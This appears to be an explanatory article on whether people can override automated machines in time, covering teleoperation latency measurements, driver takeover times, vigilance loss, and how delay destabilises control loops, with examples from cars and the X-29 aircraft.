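# Human override and latency limits in safety-critical control

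## When is a person too slow to correct a machine?

Human override is an action by which a person replaces or stops what a machine is doing. Automated cars, airliners on autopilot, surgical robots and remotely driven vehicles all depend on it to some degree. The person needs time to notice the machine's error, choose a response and carry it out. If the person and machine are connected over a network, images also need time to reach the person, and commands need time to reach the machine. Some errors leave minutes for all this and others leave less than a second, so a person with full authority over a machine may still be unable to stop it from hurting someone.

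### The control loop and its delays

Control engineers describe these machines in terms of a loop. In a car on cruise control, a sensor measures the speed, a computer compares it with the speed the driver set and works out how much throttle to apply, the engine responds, and the sensor measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a textbook on feedback, treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. If the cycle is broken, the loop is open. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop, so it burns for its set hour even if the house is already warm and cannot correct the mistake.

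A person who supervises an automatic machine forms a second control loop around the machine's own by repeatedly watching, deciding and acting. Delay in either loop means the correction responds to a state the machine has already left, and enough delay can make a sensible correction increase the error.

Latency is the time between an event at one end of a link and its arrival, as data or as a command, at the other. Remote driving, in which a person elsewhere continuously steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle, shows where latency comes from, because engineers can time most of the stages separately. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review from Coventry University, lists typical figures. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed a real car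 in Luxembourg. They fixed gyroscopes to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, and synchronised the clocks at both ends by GPS. When the operator turned the wheel, the gyroscopes measured the delay until the car's wheel moved. That movement lit the lamp, and the light sensor measured the further delay until the lamp appeared on the screen.

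| Stage | Typical value (ms) | Luxembourg car over 5G (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 17–33 | about 120, by subtraction |
| Preparing and encoding the video | 17–50 | about 39 |
| Network, vehicle to operator | 25–50 | about 15 |
| Decoding | 17–32 | about 10 |
| Display | about 44 | about 8 |
| Person | at least 200 | not measured |
| Operator's controls and command processing | treated as negligible | about 25 |
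| Network, operator to vehicle | 32 | about 10 |
| Actuator | roughly 50, sensors included | about 270, by subtraction |

The Luxembourg stages add up to about half a second without counting the person, and the network accounts for only some 25 ms of that. Moving from 4G to 5G cut the median total from 516 to 498 ms. The camera and the steering mechanism accounted for nearly 400 ms, so a better phone network would have made almost no difference to this car's delay. Those two figures deserve some caution because Provost and colleagues could not measure them directly and assigned them the time left over from the other stages. They also tested only one prototype, while it was parked. But an earlier drive with the same research vehicle also showed slow steering. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports steering delays of up to 750 ms and therefore considers the system safe only below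 20 km/h.

In other systems, the network causes most of the delay, and the delay often differs by direction. In the 4G trials of *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), messages took about 100 ms to reach the vehicle and about 300 ms to come back. A figure of "100 ms latency" would be correct for messages to the vehicle but would understate the 400 ms round trip by a factor of four. A latency figure therefore means little unless it is labelled as one-way or round-trip and the stages it includes are listed.

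Latency also varies from one message to the next, a variation engineers call jitter. The Coventry review rates jitter as a worse problem than the size of the delay. An operator can learn to steer a fixed amount early if the picture always lags by 300 ms, but not if the lag keeps changing between 100 and 400 ms.

Computation adds little delay in cruise control but a good deal when the controller is a large AI model. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) puts their computing time at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Its estimates for one such model range from 3 ms on a datacentre chip with no network link to 273 ms when the data cross a 4G link to a slow cloud server.

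*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can respond slowly even when its computer is fast. Its example is a robot that computes half a second of movement, executes all of it, and only then takes in a new image. If something changes just after an image, the robot has to finish the current computation, execute the old movements and compute once more before it responds. On hardware that needed 23 ms per computation, the worst-case delay is 546 ms. Computing the next batch of movements while the current one is still running reduces it to 46 ms.

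### Available time and intervention time

Two durations settle whether an override can work. The available time runs from the start of an error to the last moment at which a correction still prevents harm. The intervention time is what a person needs to notice the error, decide, act and have the action take effect, link delays included. The override works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}.$$

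A person's time to correct a machine starts running when the error occurs. If the machine sounds an alarm a second later, the person has one second less to respond, and if the machine fails to detect its own mistake, no alarm sounds.

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7 m in 250 ms, 14 m during the Luxembourg prototype's half-second delay, and 28 m in one second. Suppose an automated car at that speed fails to brake for a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 48 m, so a person has 1.9 seconds to intervene before the car has covered the other 52 m. A remote operator who loses half a second to the equipment has 1.4 seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the available time is under a tenth of a second, too short for anyone to react, whether in the car or remotely. At 20 km/h, the same 50 m allows more than eight seconds. Slowing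 a machine down gives its supervisor more time to intervene, and is often cheaper than reducing the link's latency.

The nuclear industry has long explicitly compared the time operators have with the time they need. NRC (2016), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, covers safety actions that a plant proposes to leave to its operators. The plant must show that the time available exceeds the time required by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both estimates. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Crews then perform the action in a plant simulator, and every crew's time plus the margin, not just the average, must fall within the time available. Under the guidance, the designer should consider automation where people cannot meet this criterion. The timescales are much longer than in driving,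 and a margin of less than 30 minutes already prompts a closer review.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event that could follow from it. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, point out that engineers can record the start of the interval exactly but set its end by subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, with a threshold that marks the onset of the hazard, but someone still has to choose that threshold. The time available for an override is therefore also an estimate, and an override that meets the limit by a tenth of a second on paper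 can't be relied on to be fast enough in practice.

### Four roles for the person

How much the comparison matters depends on what the machine does while the person is deciding. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loose talk about humans and loops, uses a distinction by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors between direct teleoperation and supervisory control. In direct teleoperation, a person continuously controls every movement of the vehicle or instrument by hand, so every delay in the loop directly affects the steering. If the operator is late, the machine carries on with the last command unless its designers have built in an alternative, such as an automatic stop.

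*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts supervisory control arrangements by the person's causal role. A person who must approve each action is a gate, because nothing happens without the approval. A person who monitors and may veto is a switch, because the machine proceeds by default and the person can redirect it. These arrangements are levels 5 and 6 on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that this small step on the scale is a difference in kind. They are clearly right where time is concerned, because a slow response holds the machine up at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

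Requiring a person's approval is safe only as long as waiting is safe. An automated car can stay in its lane while it waits for permission to change lanes, but if it has to wait for permission to brake, it will hit whatever is in front of it. Even if the person responds on time, approval can still fail gradually, through habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a person who routinely approves every output as a gate that provides no oversight.

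The inequality is strictest for a monitor with a veto, because the machine is already acting while the person works out whether it should be. How quickly the monitor can intervene depends partly on what they know when the error begins. *Humanwashing* draws on Endsley and Kiris's research into people who are "out of the loop" to distinguish a control loop from an information loop. A monitor with a working stop button is in the control loop, but may not know what the machine is currently doing. They then have to find out before they can intervene, which adds to the intervention time.

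In the remaining role, a person only sets limits beforehand, such as a top speed, a maximum force, or an area the machine may not leave. Baum and Laux take emergency braking as their example. It happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance, and revise the setting from experience, still influences what the car does. This role needs no intervention time during the emergency, but it does require foresight, because a limit that nobody thought to set gives no protection. Reviewing logs after the event, by contrast, can only change later decisions.

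The same person often holds several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's car, the occupant approves lane changes, can override the choice of route, and may have set the braking parameters months ago. Whether the human can intervene in such a car depends on which function is meant.

### Why prediction enters

Any measurement of a moving machine is out of date by the time it is used. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its latest reported position is 250 ms old, the car is now about 7 m further on, and a controller that steers by the reported position is using the wrong location. A predictor is a model that estimates the machine's present or future state from delayed data, so that a controller or an operator's display can use the estimate instead.

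A machine's own movement during a delay is easy to predict because its commands are on record, including those it has received but not yet carried out. Tang and colleagues' robot controller takes the robot's position at the last image, adds the movements the robot will make while the computer is busy, and has the model plan from the resulting position. They acknowledge that the future scene stays unknown, since no such record exists for the surroundings, and that the model still works from the old image. *EagleVLA* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that predict only the robot's own state, and adds that they become less effective as the computing delay grows.

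Prediction error is the difference between the predicted state and the actual state. Suppose a predictor assumes the car in front will hold its speed, but that car starts braking at 8 m/s² just after the last measurement. While the braking lasts, the error in the predicted position grows with the square of the delay, reaching 25 cm after 250 ms, 1 m after 500 ms and 4 m after one second.

Newer data will eventually reveal the mistake, and a person who has enough time can stop the machine or take over. But the delay that let the error grow is often part of the intervention time too. On a longer link, the predictor has to cover a longer delay and the supervisor has less chance to catch its errors, so prediction tends to be worst when human correction is weakest. Once the intervention time exceeds the available time, the machine acts on the wrong estimate before anyone can stop it. Whether anyone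 gets hurt then depends on the size of the error and the margin the designers left for it. A car following 40 m behind another has room for a four-metre error in the other car's estimated position, but a one-centimetre error is too large for a surgical instrument working a few millimetres from an artery.

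## How long does a person need to notice an error and take over?

A person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which is roughly the minimum that the Coventry review of remote driving allows for the human in the loop. Correcting a machine takes longer because the person also has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American road-safety engineers, divides a driver's response into four stages: detecting something, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do, and starting to do it. The response time ends when the driver begins to turn the wheel or press the pedal.

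A driver taking over from automation may first have to put down a phone and return their hands and feet to the controls. After taking over, they have to bring the car under stable control, and most published response times don't include the time that takes.

### Braking by a driver who is already driving

Most measured response times for ordinary drivers fall between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, according to the National Academies, and American road designers plan for 2.5 seconds so that roads suit most people. Much of the variation depends on whether the driver expects the event. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) quote the usual estimates of braking response time: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for something the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as an object suddenly entering the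 lane. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which covers four coordinated experiments, reports a lower mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

Markkula and colleagues doubt that fixed values like these describe real emergencies. They analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. They used each vehicle's deceleration to estimate when its driver began to brake, and the video to estimate how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after this growth reached a threshold, and sooner in more urgent situations. On this account, many published times are long because researchers started timing too early, for example when brake lights came on, before the gap was noticeably closing.

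A supervisor's time to respond starts when the automation makes the error, even if the danger isn't yet visible. If an automated car fails to slow for a queue of traffic, the queue may not look threatening until a second or two after the error. A driver who then brakes within a second has reacted quickly but may still be too late. Markkula and colleagues left out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the collision or closest approach, so their figure covers only drivers who had looked at the road by then.

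### Taking over from automation

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. All involved level 2 or higher on the SAE scale, the car industry's ranking of driving automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover. Takeover time ran from that request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

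The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the 520 averages differ from one another and does not directly measure how much drivers differ within an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues studied what affects takeover time in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, correlated conditions with it across all the experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combines both approaches. The comparisons within experiments are the best evidence of causation because the rest of the set-up stays the same.

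| Comparison within the same experiment | Average change in mean takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| Longer time until the collision or other limit | +1.35 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic, against an empty road* | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 |
| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 |
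| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual request only* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

Urgency and handheld devices had a clear effect in all three analyses. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly with eight seconds or less to a collision, and 3.95 seconds when they had at least 15 seconds or faced no foreseeable collision. They averaged 3.61 seconds with a device in their hands and 2.54 without one. Some of those gaps come from other differences between the experiments, which the combined model is meant to remove. Its estimates are 2.15 seconds for a driver who is watching a fixed screen and hears an urgent request, 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding the device, and 3.43 seconds if the situation is not urgent. Much of the delay from a handheld device may be physical, since in another experiment by Zhang and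 co-workers, moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the request.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to all situations. They drew on the 2019 meta-analysis without re-estimating its averages, so their review does not independently confirm those averages. They focus mainly on how much time a car should give its driver to take over.

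A meta-regression by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis relates differences in the results of 51 studies to differences in their design. According to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, they estimate that a takeover request shortens takeover time by 65%, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found, and that a head-up display shortens it by 15%. They also found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic and longer ones after urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 2019 results showed the opposite on both counts. Here, comparisons within experiments support Zhang and colleagues. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers talking on the phone took over in 2.76 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.66 seconds in heavy traffic.

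### Why people take longer when they have longer

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the collision, or to the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. All three reviews found that drivers with larger budgets take over later. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that each extra second increases takeover time by only 1.8%, but individual experiments show larger differences. Wu and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and they took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues, participants given a 60-second countdown waited 19.8 seconds before taking over.

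Drivers can reach a steering wheel in less than 20 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues explain slower takeovers by distinguishing drivers' ability to intervene quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and look at the road before they act. A mean takeover time therefore depends on the deadline as well as the driver, and does not show how quickly people could take over.

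The mean takeover time is also unreliable evidence that a short time budget is enough. Drivers who don't respond before the collision have no takeover time, so experiments leave them out of the average. With a three-second budget, every recorded time is under three seconds, no matter how many drivers failed to respond.

### The slow tail

A design's safety usually depends on how long the slowest drivers need to take over, rather than the average driver, because the slowest are the ones who collide. Takeover times spread much further above the average than below it.

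In a study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were on the phone in heavy traffic took a mean of 3.66 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds between drivers. They were travelling at 120 km/h with a time budget of seven seconds, in which the car covers 233 m. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 69 m, so a driver who means to stop has to start braking within 4.9 seconds.

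Suppose that individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time has the familiar bell shape and the times themselves have a long slow tail. The share of drivers who miss a deadline $d$ is then

$$P(T>d)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln d-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right),\qquad \mu=\ln m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Here $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $\mu$ is 1.24, and the share is 14%. One driver in seven brakes too late, although the average driver has more than a second to spare.

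In light traffic, the mean of 2.76 seconds and standard deviation of 0.88 imply that only 2% of drivers would be late. Heavy traffic raises the mean by a third and the number of late drivers more than sixfold. Link delay has a similar effect. A half-second delay, as in the Luxembourg car, would shorten the deadline to 4.4 seconds and make 23% of drivers late, even if remote operators reacted as quickly as people in the car.

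The result also depends on the assumed distribution, and increasingly so for longer deadlines. An ordinary normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives these figures for the drivers in heavy traffic:

| Deadline for braking (s) | Late drivers, log-normal | Late drivers, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 6 |
| 7 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 280 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 6 million |

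An experiment with a few dozen participants cannot show which column is right at ten seconds. The example also simplifies what drivers do, since some would steer around the obstacle and some would hurry as it came closer. Neither distribution includes a driver who has fallen asleep. If one driver in 200 does not respond at all, the failure rate will be at least 0.5% however long the deadline is. Zhang and colleagues mention sleeping drivers among the extreme cases that may cause accidents, and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their averages.

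### Touching the controls and controlling the car

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. The international standard ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean hands on the wheel or a press of a button. Liang and colleagues instead count the first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. They cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before understanding the reason for the takeover request.

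A two-degree turn of the wheel does not prove that the driver understands the situation either. Sekadakis and Yannis found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Urgency probably explains part of this, because drivers in urgent situations have to react quickly and manoeuvre violently. But stress may also make the manoeuvres worse. According to Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, high arousal speeds up large movements and impairs fine ones, and an emergency lane change needs both kinds of movement.

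To allow for this, Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for everything that follows. They subtracted the measured takeover times from the budgets that ten studies recommended, and got an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. The buffer figure is rough because it depends partly on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. Eight of the eleven studies in their table recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Still, in an experiment that varied the buffer from three to six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. The World Road Association's figure for ordinary driving is similar. According to the National Academies, it allows drivers four to six seconds to adapt to an unusual or complex situation, on top of their normal response time.

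Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by making the request earlier. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to predict each driver's takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking, and to set the time budget accordingly. That would help with predictable differences between drivers, but the prediction would have to be accurate for slow drivers in particular, for whom experiments supply the least data. A fixed takeover period prescribed by law has the same difficulty and cannot be adjusted to the driver.

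### Volunteers and test drivers

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on those results, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that participants knew they were in an experiment. Most had also come to a session in which something was bound to happen. Studies also usually give participants practice, which an owner whose car has worked faultlessly for months does not get. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that almost all began with a practice drive, usually including some changes between automated and manual control. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, and drivers are about a second faster the second time.

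Simulators can also slow people down, because participants are in no danger and may feel little need to hurry. The net effect on average takeover time is uncertain. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality after allowing for other factors. Simulator studies most clearly lack evidence on outcomes, since only eight of the 36 reported a crash rate.

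There is little evidence on trained test drivers, who would be a natural comparison. Liang and colleagues used data from Favarò and colleagues on 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had reported. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, and the average over all cases was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from simulator studies. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. Another explanation is that the drivers were probably professionals watching for failures, although the review does not identify them. The overall average is also close to the fastest manufacturer's, so companies with short times must have supplied most of the cases, and the manufacturers may not all have timed the same thing. About one second is a plausible takeover time for an alert professional who expects trouble, but designers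 have no grounds for assuming that customers would react as quickly.

### Losing vigilance

People who monitor a reliable machine gradually become less attentive to it. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the automation and handle whatever they could not automate. Laboratory research had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without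 taking in what they mean.

The half-hour figure comes from laboratory tasks and is not fixed for drivers, whose surroundings keep changing. Evidence from cars is less uniform. Soares and colleagues describe drivers becoming bored or tired and less aware of the traffic even at low levels of automation. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza refer to simulator experiments in which drivers responded late to conflicts after a period of automated driving. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, found that earlier studies disagreed about mental workload and about whether drivers glance away from the road much more often under partial automation. An hour-long experiment may also be too short to show habits that owners develop over months. In some crashes of automated cars, the driver never took over.

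Bainbridge's argument rests on skill as well as attention. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge expected such operators to overshoot. An expert knows roughly how large a correction to make, but someone out of practice makes one, waits to see what happens and corrects again, which can make the process oscillate.

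## Why does delay make a control loop unstable?

Bainbridge expected out-of-practice operators to overshoot. Even a computer that calculates every correction exactly will overshoot if its measurements are old enough, because it keeps correcting an error that no longer exists.

### A correction that arrives late

Suppose a car is running parallel to the centre of its lane, 10 cm too far to the right, when the driver switches on a lane-keeping controller. The controller moves the car sideways at a speed proportional to the error. Without delay, the car would slow down as it neared the centre and settle there. With a delay of $\tau$ seconds around the loop, the correction at any moment depends on where the car was $\tau$ seconds earlier:

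$$\frac{de}{dt}=-K\,e(t-\tau).$$

Here $e$ is the error and $K$, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. If $K$ is 3 per second, an error of 10 cm produces a sideways speed of 30 cm/s.

Take a delay of half a second. For the first half-second the controller is still working from measurements that put the car 10 cm to the right, so it moves the car left at a steady 30 cm/s. The car reaches the centre after a third of a second, but the measurement of that moment won't affect the steering for another half-second. The car is already 5 cm too far left when the correction starts to weaken, and 10 cm too far left when it stops. The controller then pushes the car back to the right, and again stops too late. Solving the equation for three delays gives the furthest point of each swing:

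| Delay (s) | First swing, to the left (cm) | Second, to the right (cm) | Third, to the left (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 19.0 |

With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the controller turns an error into a growing oscillation, although it could have removed that error in under a second without the delay.

The boundary between shrinking and growing swings lies where the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late. The controller then pushes the car towards the centre half of the time and away from it the other half. Any later, and it pushes the wrong way most of the time. A steady oscillation $e=\sin\omega t$ satisfies the equation only if $\omega\tau=\pi/2$ and $\omega=K$, so the loop is stable only if

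$$K\tau<\frac{\pi}{2}\approx 1.57.$$

The limit is 0.52 seconds for $K=3$ per second and 0.26 seconds for $K=6$, so a controller that reacts twice as strongly can tolerate only half the delay. With the Luxembourg prototype's half-second delay, the first loop would be barely stable and the second highly unstable.

### Phase margin and delay margin

Real loops also contain lags other than pure delay, such as the time a steering motor takes to turn the wheels. Engineers therefore use a more general test that follows a sine wave once around the loop. The loop gain is the factor by which the wave's size changes, and the phase lag is how late the wave returns, measured as an angle with 360° for a full cycle. Feedback is supposed to oppose the error, but a wave that returns half a cycle late reinforces it, and if the wave has not shrunk, the oscillation sustains itself. According to lecture notes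 from MIT OpenCourseWare, high gain corrects errors quickly, but the gain has to fall below 1 before the phase lag reaches 180°.

The crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, is the frequency at which the gain equals 1. The phase margin, $\varphi_m$, is the extra lag that would bring the loop to 180° at that frequency. A delay leaves the size of the wave unchanged and adds a lag of $\omega$ times the delay, so the largest extra delay the loop can take, its delay margin, is

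$$\tau_{\text{margin}}=\frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c},$$

with the phase margin in radians. In the lane-keeping example the crossover frequency is simply $K$, and the phase margin is $\pi/2-K\tau$. With $K=3$ and an existing delay of 0.25 seconds, the phase margin is 0.82 radians, or 47°, and the delay margin is 0.27 seconds. With $K=6$ and the same delay, only 4° and 12 milliseconds remain. That second loop is stable on paper, but replacing a camera that takes 17 ms per image with one that takes 33 ms would destabilise it.

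A phase margin in degrees can make a loop seem safer over a slow link than it is, because the extra delay the loop can tolerate also depends on its crossover frequency. A margin of 45° allows 0.79 seconds of extra delay if the crossover frequency is 1 radian per second, but only 0.08 seconds if it is 10. This calculation assumes that the extra delay is constant, so it doesn't show how much jitter the loop can tolerate.

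### Machines that diverge by themselves

Unlike the car in the example, which stays where it is if nobody corrects it, a broomstick balanced on a hand falls faster the further it leans. An error that grows at a rate $p$ is multiplied by $e^{p\tau}$ during a delay of $\tau$, before any correction for it can take effect. For $p=3$ per second, an error of 1 cm becomes about 2 cm after 0.25 seconds, 4.5 cm after half a second and 90 cm after 1.5 seconds.

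Designers of an ordinary loop can cope with a longer delay by lowering the gain and accepting slower corrections. They have much less freedom with a diverging system, since a correction weaker than the divergence never catches up. In the loop

$$\frac{de}{dt}=p\,e(t)-K\,e(t-\tau),$$

$K$ must exceed $p$ but be small enough to avoid the oscillation described above. With $p=3$ and a delay of 0.25 seconds, only gains between 3 and about 4.5 per second work. As the delay approaches $1/p$, a third of a second here, the usable range shrinks to nothing. A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing, or that uses a predictor, can tolerate a longer delay, but the error still grows during that delay.

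Engineers deliberately build some aircraft to diverge in this way. Gunter Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (2003), first given as a lecture in 1989, explains why. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because when the nose rises, lift increases and pushes the nose up further. A stable aircraft avoids this but needs a tail that pushes downwards for balance, which adds weight and works against the wings. Removing some of that stability makes an aircraft more efficient and quicker to manoeuvre.

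The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was an extreme case. Its designers wanted it to be mildly unstable at supersonic speed, but the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows to subsonic speed. At subsonic speed, the X-29's pitch error could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. A falling stick of length $L$ diverges at a rate of $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, so Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. He did not expect a pilot to manage that for long without automatic help.

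Stein's explanation rests on a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode. Let $S$ be the size of a disturbance with feedback divided by its size without. For a loop with one diverging motion,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi p.$$

The integral is zero if nothing diverges, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. Stein compares this to digging a ditch, where soil can be moved but not eliminated. Divergence makes the integral positive, which requires extra amplification, and the designer can only place it at frequencies where the hardware still responds predictably. On the X-29, the bending of the fuselage and computers that updated 80 times a second limited this range to about 40 radians per second. Stein puts a person's limit at 10 to 15. If a person spread the amplification evenly up to that limit, a divergence of 6 per second would amplify disturbances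 by a factor of 3.5 to 6.6, and a very small imperfection could then make the loop unstable.

Even under computer control, the X-29's best possible phase margin was about 35°, below the 45° that military specifications required, so it flew only under a special exemption. It completed 374 test flights without incident. Its pilots could direct the computer, but they couldn't override it by switching it off and flying the aircraft themselves. The aircraft therefore carried three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones as backup.

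A computer cannot stabilise such a machine against every disturbance either, because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. If a command or a gust pushes the error beyond what they can counteract, the aircraft diverges even with its controls at their limit. Stein reports that the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached such limits. He finds the same pattern in the Chernobyl accident of 1986. At low power the reactor diverged at an estimated rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, and the control rods were too slow to stop it even at their maximum insertion speed.

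### A person as part of the loop

People who steer by hand face the same limits. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) studied how a practised person follows a moving target. In their introductory examples, a professional instructor pilot watched the error on a screen and tried to remove it with a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger. The simulated machine's response changed from one test to the next.

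When the stick set the machine's rate of movement, as steering does for a car's heading, the pilot's output was nearly a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the acceleration, as in a spacecraft without damping, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With a machine that diverged at a rate of 2 per second, the delay fell to 0.07 seconds, much less than the fifth of a second needed to react to a light, probably because the pilot was following a continuous movement instead of waiting for a signal. McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by eye from the recordings, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

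The pilot changed strategy to suit each machine, but the combination of pilot and machine behaved in much the same way every time. Near the crossover frequency,

$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega)\approx\frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau_e}}{j\omega},$$

where $Y_p$ is the person's response, $Y_c$ the machine's, and $\tau_e$ the person's effective delay. This is McRuer's crossover model. It describes the lane-keeping loop from the start of this section, with $\omega_c$ in place of $K$, and is stable only if $\omega_c\tau_e$ is less than $\pi/2$.

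A network link adds its round-trip delay to $\tau_e$, so a remote operator has to correct more slowly to keep the same phase margin. An operator who keeps correcting at the old pace will oscillate. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, a pilot can keep a 45° margin at a crossover frequency of 5.6 radians per second. If a link adds half a second, the crossover frequency has to fall to 1.2 radians per second, which increases the error. By McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb, if the target's movements contain frequencies up to $\omega_i$, well below crossover, the mean squared error is about $\tfrac13(\omega_i/\omega_c)^2$ times the mean square of the movement. The typical error is therefore inversely proportional to the crossover frequency, and becomes 4.6 times as large in this example.

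MathWorks, which sells simulation software that includes the crossover model of human control, warns that the model holds only near the crossover frequency and not for sudden inputs such as a step. The model describes a trained person who is already steering, not a supervisor who looks up from a phone and takes the wheel.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

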